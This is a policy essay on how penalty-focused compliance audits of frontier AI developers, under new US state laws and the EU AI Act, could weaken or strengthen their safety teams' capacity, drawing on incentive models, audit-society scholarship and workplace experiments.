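# Effects of compliance auditing on organisational capacity in AI developers

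## Compliance audits of AI developers and what organisational capacity means

In a compliance audit, someone outside the work examines whether an organisation followed stated rules or its own published commitments. City governments, hospitals, banks and airlines have long experience of such audits, but companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have almost none. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers' safety practices, starting in 2028, according to the National Law Review.

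AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. Audits are useful because outsiders have few ways of knowing whether the companies follow these policies. But there is a worry, much older than AI, that audits can also make an organisation work less well. They take up staff time, and where a finding can lead to a fine or bad press, staff may start choosing the action that is easiest to justify to an auditor over the one they expect to work best (defensive behaviour). If this went far enough, the organisation would pass its audits but do worse work. Audits can also help an organisation, since an auditor may find a job that nobody was doing, and a safety team can point to the coming audit when a manager wants to skip a test.

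The question matters more than usual in AI policy because the first laws rely heavily on developers' own competence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting AI companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management while government bodies check the companies' claims. If that checking eroded the companies' expertise, there would be less reason to trust them with designing their own risk management.

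### What a compliance auditor looks at

American law now has at least one definition of an AI audit. The statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs for an AI system in order to comply with state law, so the auditor examines the company's conduct.

A model evaluation examines the AI system rather than the developer. An evaluator gives the model tasks, perhaps trying to extract instructions for making a pathogen, and records the output. A compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the evaluation it had promised, on schedule, and whether the right people read the results before release. A developer may follow every line of a poor framework and release a dangerous model, while one with sloppy records may happen to have a harmless model. The Illinois General Assembly's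 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the roles separate by requiring a large developer both to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments and to retain an auditor. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office holds both powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office can demand documents from developers and commission independent evaluations of their models, with access to source code. The line may blur in California as well, since SB 813 reserves the title "independent verification organization" for auditors who have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and one firm could easily sell both services.

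Performance auditors ask whether the work succeeded. For a safety team, that would mean asking whether it found a dangerous capability before users did, or whether its safeguards stopped anyone from misusing the model. This is the question most people care about, but it is much harder to answer than whether a form is complete.

Advance approval means that an official must give permission before the organisation acts, as with a new medicine. No American state has given an official that power over frontier models. Illinois comes closest in form. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contact people, so it serves as a registration and involves no judgement about safety. This difference matters when reading the research, because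 a study of firms waiting months for a permit measures the effects of waiting and is little help in understanding what happens to people who act first and are held accountable later.

A compliance audit is penalty-focused when its main consequence is punishment for the deviations it finds, with little credit for results or help in correcting faults. This is a matter of degree, and it depends less on the auditor's checklist than on what follows a finding. Suppose an auditor discovers that a team has no record of a required test. In one system, the auditor tells the team, suggests a fix and returns in three months. In another, the finding goes to a prosecutor. The Illinois law has elements of both. The auditor's report includes recommendations where there are deviations to correct, but a redacted copy goes to the Attorney General, who can seek a civil penalty from a developer that broke its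 own framework, even if no harm resulted.

### Five parts of organisational capacity

Organisational capacity is an organisation's ability to do its work well. That definition could cover anything a company dislikes about regulation, so the term is more useful when split into parts that an observer could check: skilled staff, their time, their knowledge, their freedom to use judgement, and honest internal information.

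An AI developer might have a team of twelve that assesses whether each new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. One member is a virologist who can tell a harmless textbook answer from one that would save an attacker months of work. If she resigns and the company replaces her with a generalist, the team loses capacity even though it still has twelve people. An outsider could see this loss by looking at resignations, vacancies and qualifications.

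If a team has three weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and its virologist spends four of those days assembling papers for an auditor, she has four fewer days for testing. Time is the easiest part of organisational capacity to measure because calendars and timesheets already record it, which also makes it easy to give time too much weight.

Knowledge is what the team has learned and can still use. Suppose it found out last year that one of its standard tests gives falsely low scores when the questions look too much like an exam. If only one person remembers this, the team loses the knowledge when that person leaves. A written record prevents this, so an auditor who insists on documentation may help the team. A fair way to check whether the team has kept its knowledge is to see if a newcomer can rerun last year's test and get the same result.

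During testing, a model may produce a strange result that the test plan does not cover. A tester who is free to use judgement can skip the next item on the plan to investigate. But a tester who expects an auditor to treat any departure from the plan as a breach may finish the plan first, and perhaps never return to the result. Researchers could observe this part of organisational capacity, the freedom to use judgement, by counting how often staff depart from procedure and looking at how managers respond.

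The last of the five parts is honest internal information, which depends on staff reporting problems to their superiors. For example, an engineer might notice that a faulty filter removed the model's worst answers before anybody scored them, making the score reported to the director too reassuring. The director needs the engineer to record the fault and report it. This part is the hardest of the five to observe, because a drop in reported mistakes can mean either that staff made fewer mistakes or that they reported fewer of them. Comparing the faults that staff report themselves with those that outsiders discover helps to distinguish the two.

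One of these parts can fall while another rises. The same audit could take a week of the team's time and leave the team with far better records. Researchers would find every audit harmful if they counted only hours, and beneficial if they counted only documents. Readers therefore need to know which part a researcher measured before they can interpret a finding that audits "reduced capacity".

A developer can also become slower without becoming weaker, and lawmakers may have wanted the delay. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A review that could never delay a release would be pointless. If our team's three weeks become six and it spends the extra three testing, the model comes out later but the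 company has become better at managing risk. If the team spends them reconstructing old records, the release is just as late and the team has gained little or nothing. The release date is the same in both cases, so an assessment of capacity has to examine how people used the extra time and whether their work was better at the end of it.

Slowness can, however, turn into lost capacity if good people leave for a faster rival. The effect of an audit also depends on which kind of capacity is considered. Moving twenty engineers from building models to checking them reduces a company's output of models but increases its ability to catch dangerous ones. Since the new laws concern catastrophic risk, the ability to find and control such risk is the most important capacity to track. A fall in the number of models released would be weak evidence that an audit had damaged that ability.

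### Who faces an audit, and when

The laws in California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training on the same model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, of which there are currently a handful, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on new models when they release them, and report serious incidents. In all three states, a company that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty, so the state can enforce commitments that began as voluntary.

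The states differ on auditing. California's law, whose requirements began in January 2026 according to Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws*, does not require audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a 2025 draft that would have required them from 2030, late enough for the young AI auditing industry to grow to meet demand. The final Act dropped this requirement. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no counterpart to the Illinois audit in either state's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation will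 cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The new maximums appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026).

Two further California laws deal with the auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to write criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. Its text expressly allows developers to go without an audit, and a California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary. The companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors, sets rules on their independence, and will bar anyone unregistered from selling or conducting covered AI audits. Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directed a legislative commission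 to consider whether a framework for independent verification organisations would be feasible.

The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission investigate providers of general-purpose models when it chooses, rather than requiring a yearly audit. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The providers' duties took effect before these powers did. They have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* limits fines to intentional or negligent conduct, and makes it a separate offence to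 ignore a request for information or answer it misleadingly. That should encourage companies to be candid with the regulator, but it may also give their lawyers a reason to review every answer before it is sent.

| Measure | Key dates | Audit duty for developers | Maximum penalty | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation | California Legislature |
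| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; disclosure filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures | Illinois General Assembly |
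| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None | None for developers | GovBuddy |
| California AB 1405 | Law since 9 September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 | None | Auditors can lose their registration | CalMatters |
| Virginia HB 797 | Report due by 1 November 2026 | None | None | Virginia General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | No yearly audit; investigation at the Commission's choice | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini |

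The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading companies it is far less. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the money alone seems unlikely to change how a large developer behaves. A public finding that the company broke its word, or damage to the career of whoever signed the form, might well matter more. The European ceiling, by contrast, grows with the company. Once turnover passes €500 million, 3% of it exceeds €15 million, and at €10 billion it reaches €300 million.

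The timing is also awkward, because Illinois audits begin on the day California's agency must have its criteria ready, and a year before California closes the market to unregistered auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, likens the new auditors to the accounting firms that sign off on company finances. The comparison describes the role fairly, but accountants work from detailed rules developed over generations, whereas the only generally recognised framework for AI risk that the Coalition names is a voluntary one from 2023. The first AI auditors will therefore have to decide many questions themselves, and developers will have to guess their decisions.

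The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would require independent audits under a single national standard, according to the National Law Review. Illinois already allows developers to comply with its law by following a designated federal law, provided the federal audit requirements are at least as strict.

### Borrowing evidence from public bodies

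No mandatory audit of a frontier developer's safety practices has run long enough for anyone to study its effects. None can begin in Illinois for another year, and the Commission has held its powers for only four months. Even after the Illinois audits start, their effects will be hard to isolate, because the audits will reach a handful of companies at about the same time, leaving no similar group of unaudited developers for comparison, and those companies will be changing fast for many other reasons. For some years, then, evidence about how audits affect organisations will have to come from elsewhere, and the largest body of research concerns government.

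AI safety teams are reasonably comparable to many public bodies. Both depend on specialists whose work outsiders find difficult to judge, and both produce results that are hard to measure. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents are rare, so a team that prevents one will have the same record for years as a team that was lucky. Child protection offices have much the same problem, since nobody can identify the children who would otherwise have been harmed. When auditors cannot see results, they tend to check procedure instead, which creates a risk of box-ticking (meeting the letter of a requirement without serving its purpose). Staff in both settings also know that one disaster can bring public blame and wipe out the credit for a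 decade of competent work.

AI developers do differ from public bodies, but the differences do not all have the same effect. A developer with $500 million in revenue can hire people to deal with the auditor and leave its specialists alone, which a city department on a fixed budget often cannot. Public-sector figures may therefore overstate how much time AI companies would lose. Managers at these companies also have a profit motive to hide faults, which civil servants mostly lack, and this strengthens the case for an outside check. Competition probably makes staff more likely to leave, because a safety researcher tired of paperwork can join a nearby rival, while a child protection worker may have only one such employer within reach. The effect of high pay is less clear, because it may keep people in jobs they have come to dislike or give them the savings to quit.

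AI developers also change faster than towns do. When an auditor examines a town's accounts for last year, the roads and contracts are still there, but an auditor of an AI developer may be examining tests that the company has since abandoned, on a model it has since replaced. Rules will therefore go out of date sooner, and staff will more often face compliance uncertainty, meaning that they cannot know in advance whether an auditor will later judge an action to be a breach.

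For these reasons, the public-sector research is a better guide to the kinds of reaction to expect than to their size. If officials in several different bodies stop admitting mistakes once mistakes are punished, it would be surprising if AI engineers did not do the same. But studies of local government cannot be used to estimate how many hours an audit will take from a testing team. Hospitals, nuclear plants and airlines are somewhat closer comparisons, since many of them are businesses with highly trained staff, but their technology changes more slowly and they have decades of accident records to learn from.

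AI developers write many of the rules they are audited against, which public officials can seldom do. A mayor, for example, cannot rewrite the procurement law that an auditor will apply. All three states let a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that fears a finding can therefore commit to less the next year, and studies of public officials give little idea how often companies will do this.

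## Why penalties for detected errors could lower capacity, and why they could raise it

The basic argument for punishing the faults that an audit finds is that people break rules less often when they expect to be punished. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, gave this argument its standard economic form. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit is greater than whatever the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment lowers that benefit, so either should make offences rarer. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it applies easily enough to a broken safety commitment.

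Suppose a product manager at an AI developer can release a model a week early by skipping a test that the company's safety framework promises. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.) The early release is worth 30 to the manager. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 200 is an expected loss of 20, so the manager skips the test. Doubling either the chance or the penalty raises the expected loss to 40, so the manager lets the test go ahead. The testing team then gets a week of work it would otherwise have lost, so the penalty has raised the company's capacity. The fines in the new American state laws are small relative to a large developer's revenue, so the penalty that deters such a manager is more likely to be personal, such as a lost promotion or a reputation for bringing the company bad press.

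Becker looked for the level of enforcement that gave the lowest total of harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. Past some point, more enforcement costs more than the offences it prevents, so he did not recommend eliminating every offence. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes this as an optimal amount of crime. The total also depends on the type of punishment. A fine costs society almost nothing, because somebody else receives the money, whereas a prison term hurts both the prisoner and the taxpayer. Driving a skilled tester out of the profession is more like the prison term, since she loses her career, the company loses her knowledge, and nobody receives anything in return.

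A regulator with few auditors might favour rare, heavy penalties because Becker shows that they can deter offenders at least as well as frequent, light ones. If offenders care only about their average loss, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a penalty of 2,000 deters them as well as a one-in-ten chance of 200, and it needs far less policing. If they dislike risk, the rare, heavy penalty deters them more. Becker mentions one possible drawback: judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. An auditor may likewise hesitate to write down a finding that will end someone's career.

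In this model, people choose their offences and only offenders are penalised. But a fault found in an audit may be an accident, the rule may be unclear, or the auditor may be wrong. Most of the ways penalties could damage an organisation start from one of these possibilities.

### Blame that falls on action

Consider an engineer who is deciding whether to run an optional safety test. She will run it if

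s·b > c + p·F

Here b is the value of the test to the organisation, and s is the share of that value that she herself feels, through pride, praise or pay. On the other side, c is the effort the test takes her, p is the chance that an auditor finds a procedural fault in how she ran it, and F is the personal penalty if that happens.

Let b = 100, s = 0.1, c = 4, p = 0.1 and F = 80. Her share of the benefit is sb = 10, and her effort plus the expected penalty is c + pF = 4 + 8 = 12, so she skips the test. The organisation misses a gain of 100 that would have taken an effort of 4. She has done nothing wrong and would be quite hard to criticise. The problem arises because she feels a tenth of the benefit but bears the whole penalty, and because she risks the penalty only if she runs the test, since an auditor can't find a fault in the paperwork of a test that nobody ran.

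The organisation has two obvious remedies. It can cut F to 20, which lowers the right side to 6, and she runs the test because 10 is more than 6. Or it can leave F at 80 and add an expected penalty of 6 for omitting a test she should have run. Running the test is then worth 16 to her, 10 as before plus the avoided penalty of 6, which is more than 12.

Neither remedy is complete, because each lowers the value below which she skips a test only from 120 to 60, so she still skips a test worth 50 to the organisation. Adopting both goes too far, because she will then run a test of any value, even one worth 1 that takes her an effort of 4, much as a doctor may order a needless scan to be safe from complaints. Omissions are also hard to punish, because only a technically able auditor can tell that a competent engineer would have run a further test, whereas anyone can see that a signature is missing.

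So far the engineer could avoid a fault only by doing less. Now suppose she can cut the chance of a fault from 0.1 to 0.02 by putting 3 more units of effort into getting the procedure right. With F at 80, her effort and expected penalty for a careful test add up to 4 + 3 + 1.6 = 8.6, which is less than 10, so she runs the test carefully. With F at 20, the total is 7.4 for a careful test and only 6 for a careless one, so she runs it carelessly. In this version of the example, the heavier penalty produces better work.

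The effect of penalties therefore depends largely on whether staff can avoid faults with reasonable effort. Where the rules are clear and care prevents faults, penalties should make people careful. Under compliance uncertainty, extra care gives an engineer little protection, and the safest course is to do only what the rules require. The first AI audits seem likely to be closer to the uncertain case because they will have few settled standards. Rare but severe penalties would make this worse. A risk-averse engineer will fear a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing her career more than the expected loss would suggest, and this fear will deter her from running a useful test just as it deters a manager from cheating.

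### Audited and unaudited work

Auditors check only some of what a testing team does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills being tested. Both could be right, because a reward for measured work makes people try harder and also shifts their attention towards that work. A penalty for gaps in audited work has the same two effects, since avoiding the penalty is a kind of reward.

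A small model makes it possible to see when the critics are right. It is a simplified relative of the one in the paper. An engineer puts effort e₁ into audited work, such as completing the promised tests, and effort e₂ into unaudited work, such as following up strange results. Each unit of audited work brings her w, and each unit of unaudited work brings her v, which may consist entirely of interest in the problem and the respect of colleagues. The effort costs her

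½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how one kind of work affects the other. When k is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder. When it is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier. She chooses the two efforts that make w·e₁ + v·e₂ minus this cost as large as possible. At that point, one more unit of either kind of work brings in exactly what it costs, so

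w = e₁ + k·e₂ and v = e₂ + k·e₁

Solving the two equations together gives

e₁ = (w − k·v) / (1 − k²) and e₂ = (v − k·w) / (1 − k²)

Now set v at 10 and let a stricter audit raise w from 8 to 14.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Reward for audited work (w) | Audited effort (e₁) | Unaudited effort (e₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals, k = 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Rivals, k = 0.5 | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Complements, k = −0.5 | 8 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
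| Complements, k = −0.5 | 14 | 25.3 | 22.7 |

When the two kinds of work are rivals, the stricter audit raises the engineer's audited work from four units to twelve and cuts her unaudited work from eight to four. If w reached 20, she would stop doing unaudited work altogether. An auditor would see only the improvement in audited work. The organisation is worse off if a unit of unaudited work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of audited work, even before counting the engineer's extra effort.

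Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best reward gives the same threshold. If the auditor measures audited work perfectly, the best w in this example equals the value of a unit of audited work minus k times the value of a unit of unaudited work. When k is 0.5, the best w falls to zero if a unit of unaudited work is worth twice as much as a unit of audited work. When k is negative, the best w is higher than the value of the audited work alone, because the reward also increases unaudited work.

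Audited work and other work most often compete for time. A team with three weeks before a release cannot spend the same hour filling in a form and investigating an odd result. The two become complements when the audited work produces something that the other work needs. If an auditor requires a log of every prompt and setting, an engineer who sees something strange can reproduce it in minutes, when it might otherwise take her a day to work out what she had done. Even the same type of document can help or hinder the other work. A log that the testing software writes automatically will probably help her, while a narrative that she has to write for the auditor a month later will mostly take up her time.

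In the most extreme case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If both draw on the same pool of effort, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk, because any bonus would lead the builder to shift all effort from detail to punctuality. The result depends on the assumption that people willingly do some work without a reward, which seems reasonable for safety researchers.

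They also suggest solving this by giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI developer could do this by hiring compliance staff to assemble the records and leaving its testers alone. This would only partly work, because compliance staff can collect the logs but would still need the tester to explain why she abandoned a plan.

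### Misconduct, red tape and honest error

Penalties make most sense against people who gain from breaking the rules, but in many organisations those people may account for less than half of the problem. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, divided waste in public purchasing into two kinds. Active waste benefits the official who causes it, as when a supplier pays a bribe for an inflated contract. Passive waste benefits nobody, as when red tape leads an office to overpay.

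Bandiera and colleagues distinguished active from passive waste by looking at what Italian public bodies did when a national purchasing agency offered them standard goods. An official who was profiting from an overpriced supplier would want to keep that supplier, while one who was bad at purchasing, or tied up in procedure, would welcome an easier option. If the bodies that had been paying the most were also the most likely to switch to the agency, their high prices probably reflected passive waste. On this reasoning, Bandiera and colleagues attributed 83% of the estimated waste to the passive kind. In their 2008 working paper, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti also reported that central government bodies paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, with local governments in between.

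If 17 of every 100 units of waste are active and 83 are passive, a harsh audit that ended all the active waste but increased passive waste by a little over a fifth would leave the total unchanged. Passive waste could well rise if officials responded to the audit by adding signatures and committees to protect themselves. The Italian figures undermine the assumption that whatever an auditor finds wrong is mostly dishonesty, but they do not show that harsh audits increase passive waste. They come from purchases of ordinary goods, and the link between prices and type of institution is only a correlation.

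At an AI developer, active waste might be a manager moving computing time promised to safety tests to a project that will earn a bonus. Passive waste might be an obsolete test that the team runs before every release because nobody has the authority to drop it. A penalty for departing from the test plan would stop the manager, but it would also keep the obsolete test going for years and punish an engineer who dropped it for good reasons but forgot to file the form. If the company treats her mistake as misconduct, her colleagues will learn to leave the plan alone and perhaps to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

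By the same logic, audits should do the most good where abuse is common. In a model by Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli, the government must also be able to detect and punish the abuse.

### The audit society

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) makes a broader case against auditing. He argues that political demands for accountability have pushed organisations to make their work auditable, and that audits often harm the organisations they examine by bringing in values of their own. An earlier paper of his, which Maltby (2007) examines in detail in *There is no such thing as audit society*, describes how this happens. Auditors cannot watch everyone work, so they inspect the organisation's own system for monitoring itself. The organisation then has a reason to build a system that is easy to inspect and to define good work as whatever the system records. Being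 audited brings the organisation respect whether or not the audit had any substance, and auditing continues even when it fails, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether it worked.

Much of this applies to AI developers. California's SB 813 describes an audit of internal controls, which is the type of audit Power had in mind, and developers can fill their own safety frameworks with promises that are easy to check. For example, a promise to run four specified tests before release is much easier to audit than a promise to investigate any result the developer does not understand, though the second may well be more valuable.

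Maltby criticises Power for never defining an audit, so that he treats company accounts, university research rankings and product standards as the same thing. She points out that a British product standard also helps buyers avoid dangerous electrical goods. She objects, too, that he leaves out the people who want audits. In the mid-nineteenth century, the small investors who owned Oldham's cotton companies appointed fellow shareholders as amateur auditors, and the companies printed the audited accounts in local newspapers. The larger investors who later bought them out preferred financial controls and inside knowledge. The public today is in much the same position towards an AI developer as those small investors were towards the mill, because it has no inside knowledge. An audit may also reveal problems that its sponsor would rather not hear about. Maltby's example is a 1997 audit, paid for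 by Nike, that found lethal dangers to the company's workers in Vietnam.

She ends by calling the whole complaint "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This is a weak argument, since people who resent being accountable may still be right about the hours they lose. But it is a useful warning for anyone reading surveys in which professionals describe how audits harm them.

*In Search of the Audit Society* (Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey, 2000) used reports and interviews to look for Power's audit society in British health care, policing and schools. It found that audit was one part of a larger "performance measurement society" that also included inspection and self-assessment. This makes it hard to tell which harms audit causes, because a head teacher who seems worn out by audit may really be worn out by inspections. Bowerman and colleagues still regarded public audit as an increasingly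 questionable function.

In *The audit society*, Power (2000) accepts that many of his claims need more empirical support and that researchers have yet to show that the growth of auditing extends beyond Britain. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) takes up the criticisms that he relied too much on British cases, had no theory of the mechanism, and sampled on the dependent variable, meaning that he chose cases because they showed the effect in question. Cases of damaging audits are easy to find, but collecting them doesn't show how often audits do damage. Maltby had also raised this point, citing a comparison of eight countries by Hood and colleagues in which the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined.

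*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) had by then supplied the missing mechanism. Power suggests that producing audit trails gradually shapes people's habits until they do so of their own accord, which would explain why auditing spreads even though so many people complain about it. He also allows that auditing is not inherently destructive and may add value, which is far from the original charge. That leaves *The Audit Society* as a plausible account of how an organisation could drift into box-ticking, with no estimate of how often this happens or how much harm it does.

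### Motivation and who stays

In the models above, the engineer's own interest in the work is fixed. According to the theory of motivation crowding, outside control can change it. People who test AI models because they think it matters may take a threat of punishment as a sign of distrust, or may come to see testing as a way to stay out of trouble, and in either case they care less about it. The best-known evidence for such a reaction is Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, in which many participants did less for a partner who imposed a minimum on them.

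In the model of audited and unaudited work, a loss of motivation would be a fall in v. Suppose the stricter audit raises w from 8 to 14, as before, but also lowers v from 10 to 7. If the two kinds of work are rivals, unaudited effort falls from 8 to zero, instead of to 4 as it would if v had not changed. If they are complements, unaudited effort stays at 18.7, because the loss of motivation cancels the whole benefit of the stricter audit to unaudited work. A fairly small change in motivation can therefore matter as much as a large change in the penalty.

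Auditing can also strengthen, or "crowd in", staff's motivation to do good work. Staff may welcome an auditor who understands the work and notices when they have done it well. Conscientious people also tend to become discouraged when they see careless colleagues promoted, and penalties for carelessness may restore their confidence in the organisation. The effect depends heavily on how staff interpret the audit, which is hard to predict from the size of the fine.

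Penalties may also affect who does the work. In the earlier example, each optional test exposed the engineer to an expected penalty of 8. An engineer who runs twenty such tests in a year faces an expected total of 160, so she has more reason to leave than a colleague who runs none, and if she is good she also has more job offers. The people who stay, and those who apply for her job, may be comfortable following a plan. But selection can also help the organisation, if the audit drives out managers who used to cut corners and attracts researchers who want to work where the company keeps its promises. In either case the effect builds up slowly, and a study that followed an organisation for only a year after its first audit would miss most of it.

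### How audits could build capacity

An audit can add to capacity when the organisation would otherwise have used its people badly, which is often the case, so it does not follow from these models that audits should be kept as small as possible. The virologist in the earlier example had three weeks to test a model before its release and lost four working days to an auditor, which left her eleven. If the product team would have cut the testing period to two weeks without the prospect of an audit, she would have had only ten. The audit then gained her a day, although her timesheet shows four days lost. Audits can also protect computing time, money and staff that a company has promised to safety work and that managers would otherwise quietly use for something else. The more of these resources managers would have diverted, the more an audit can preserve.

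Audits may also give safety staff leverage inside the company. A safety lead who asks for a delay to finish a test is usually asking colleagues to accept a certain loss now to avoid an uncertain one later, and she may be junior to them. If an auditor will look for the test in March, a manager who overrules her takes a personal risk. This argument depends on the penalty, because an auditor who could only offer advice would give her much less leverage. Holmstrom and Milgrom provide some theoretical support. They show that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by limiting the activities that compete with it, and that limits are especially useful when performance is hard to measure. A rule against releasing a model before the promised tests are complete is such a limit, and it protects testing time without requiring anyone to score how well the testers think. Nobody seems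 to have measured how much leverage safety staff gain from audits, so the argument is only plausible for now.

Record-keeping is perhaps the clearest case of a penalty raising capacity. Writing up a test properly may be worth 30 to the organisation, mostly to people who will join the team later. If the engineer receives a tenth of that benefit, she gains 3 for an effort of 4 and does not write it up. An expected penalty of 2 for a missing record is enough to make her do it. The penalty corrects a real failure, because future team members are not there to ask for the record. Good records can also protect judgement. An engineer who wrote down at the time why she departed from the plan can show an auditor her reasons, and may feel freer to depart from it again.

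Finally, an outside auditor who has examined several developers will have seen which ways of organising tests tend to fail, and can share those lessons without naming the developers involved. Competitors seldom do this for one another. Staff will learn more from the auditor if they feel able to ask questions, and they are less likely to ask if the answer could become an audit finding.

### Predictions that data could refute

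Researchers can test each of these arguments, because each implies something they could look for and fail to find.

1. When the chance of an audit or the size of the penalty rises, deliberate violations should fall. The measure has to include violations that outsiders discover, since staff may simply report fewer of their own. If it stays flat, deterrence is not working.
2. If auditors punish faults in what people do and ignore what they fail to do, staff should take fewer optional but useful actions, and the drop should be largest where the rules are least clear. If staff take just as many, fear of blame is a smaller problem than the engineer example suggests.
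3. Unaudited work should shrink where it competes with audited work for the same hours, and grow where audited work makes it easier. A finding that it moves in the same direction in both settings would count against the multitask model.
4. Audits should improve results most where abuse was common beforehand. If organisations with little abuse gain just as much, then recovering lost resources cannot be the main benefit.
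5. Where managers punish honest mistakes as misconduct, the faults that staff report themselves should fall relative to the faults that outsiders find.
6. If Power's original charge is right, records and procedures will multiply after an audit while results do not improve. Better results, judged by someone other than the auditor, would refute it for that organisation.
7. If audits damage motivation, effort on unaudited work should stay low for some time after the audits end. A quick return to the old level would suggest that staff had only been responding to the penalty.
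8. Under penalty-focused audits, the people who leave should include a growing share of skilled staff who use their judgement often. If the leavers look the same as before, the worry about selection is misplaced.
9. If audits give safety staff leverage, managers should overrule them less often, and promised tests should get their full time and computing power. If neither changes after several audits, the case for audits as a source of capacity loses one of its main supports.

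## Randomised experiments on control, autonomy and inspection

Regulators tend to visit organisations that are already in trouble, so comparing audited and unaudited organisations can make audits look harmful when they are not. Comparing one organisation before and after an audit can make the audit look helpful when it is not, because organisations often improve after an unusually bad year even without an audit. Randomised experiments avoid both problems by assigning the control at random. The people or offices that did not receive it then show roughly what the others would have done without it.

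Four experiments each cover part of the argument about audits. The first is a laboratory game that tests how people respond when somebody imposes a minimum on them. The second measures Brazilian health officials' reluctance to make a purchase that an auditor might question. The third examines what happens when procurement officers in Pakistan need fewer approvals, and the fourth examines what happens at American workplaces after a safety inspector visits. Only the American inspections closely resemble a compliance audit with penalties.

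### Control and effort in the laboratory

In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), participants played a game in which an agent decides how much to do for a principal, at the agent's own expense. Before the agent decides, the principal may impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a signal of distrust. A purely selfish agent would instead do nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one.

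Setting a minimum doesn't always hurt the principal, because it also forces selfish agents to give something. As an invented example, suppose four agents in ten are selfish and give nothing unless forced to, while the other six would give 30 if the principal trusted them. Without a minimum, the average is 18. With a minimum of 5, the selfish agents give 5 and the others, offended, drop to 10, so the average falls to 8. With a minimum of 20, everyone gives 20, which is slightly better for the principal than setting no minimum. Falk and Kosfeld found that the principal's payoff did not consistently rise or fall as control increased.

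An audit of a developer's promised tests works somewhat like the minimum set in the game. If people reacted to audits as they did in the game, the worst combination would be an undemanding safety framework and a strict auditor, because conscientious testers would feel distrusted and careless ones would be required to do little.

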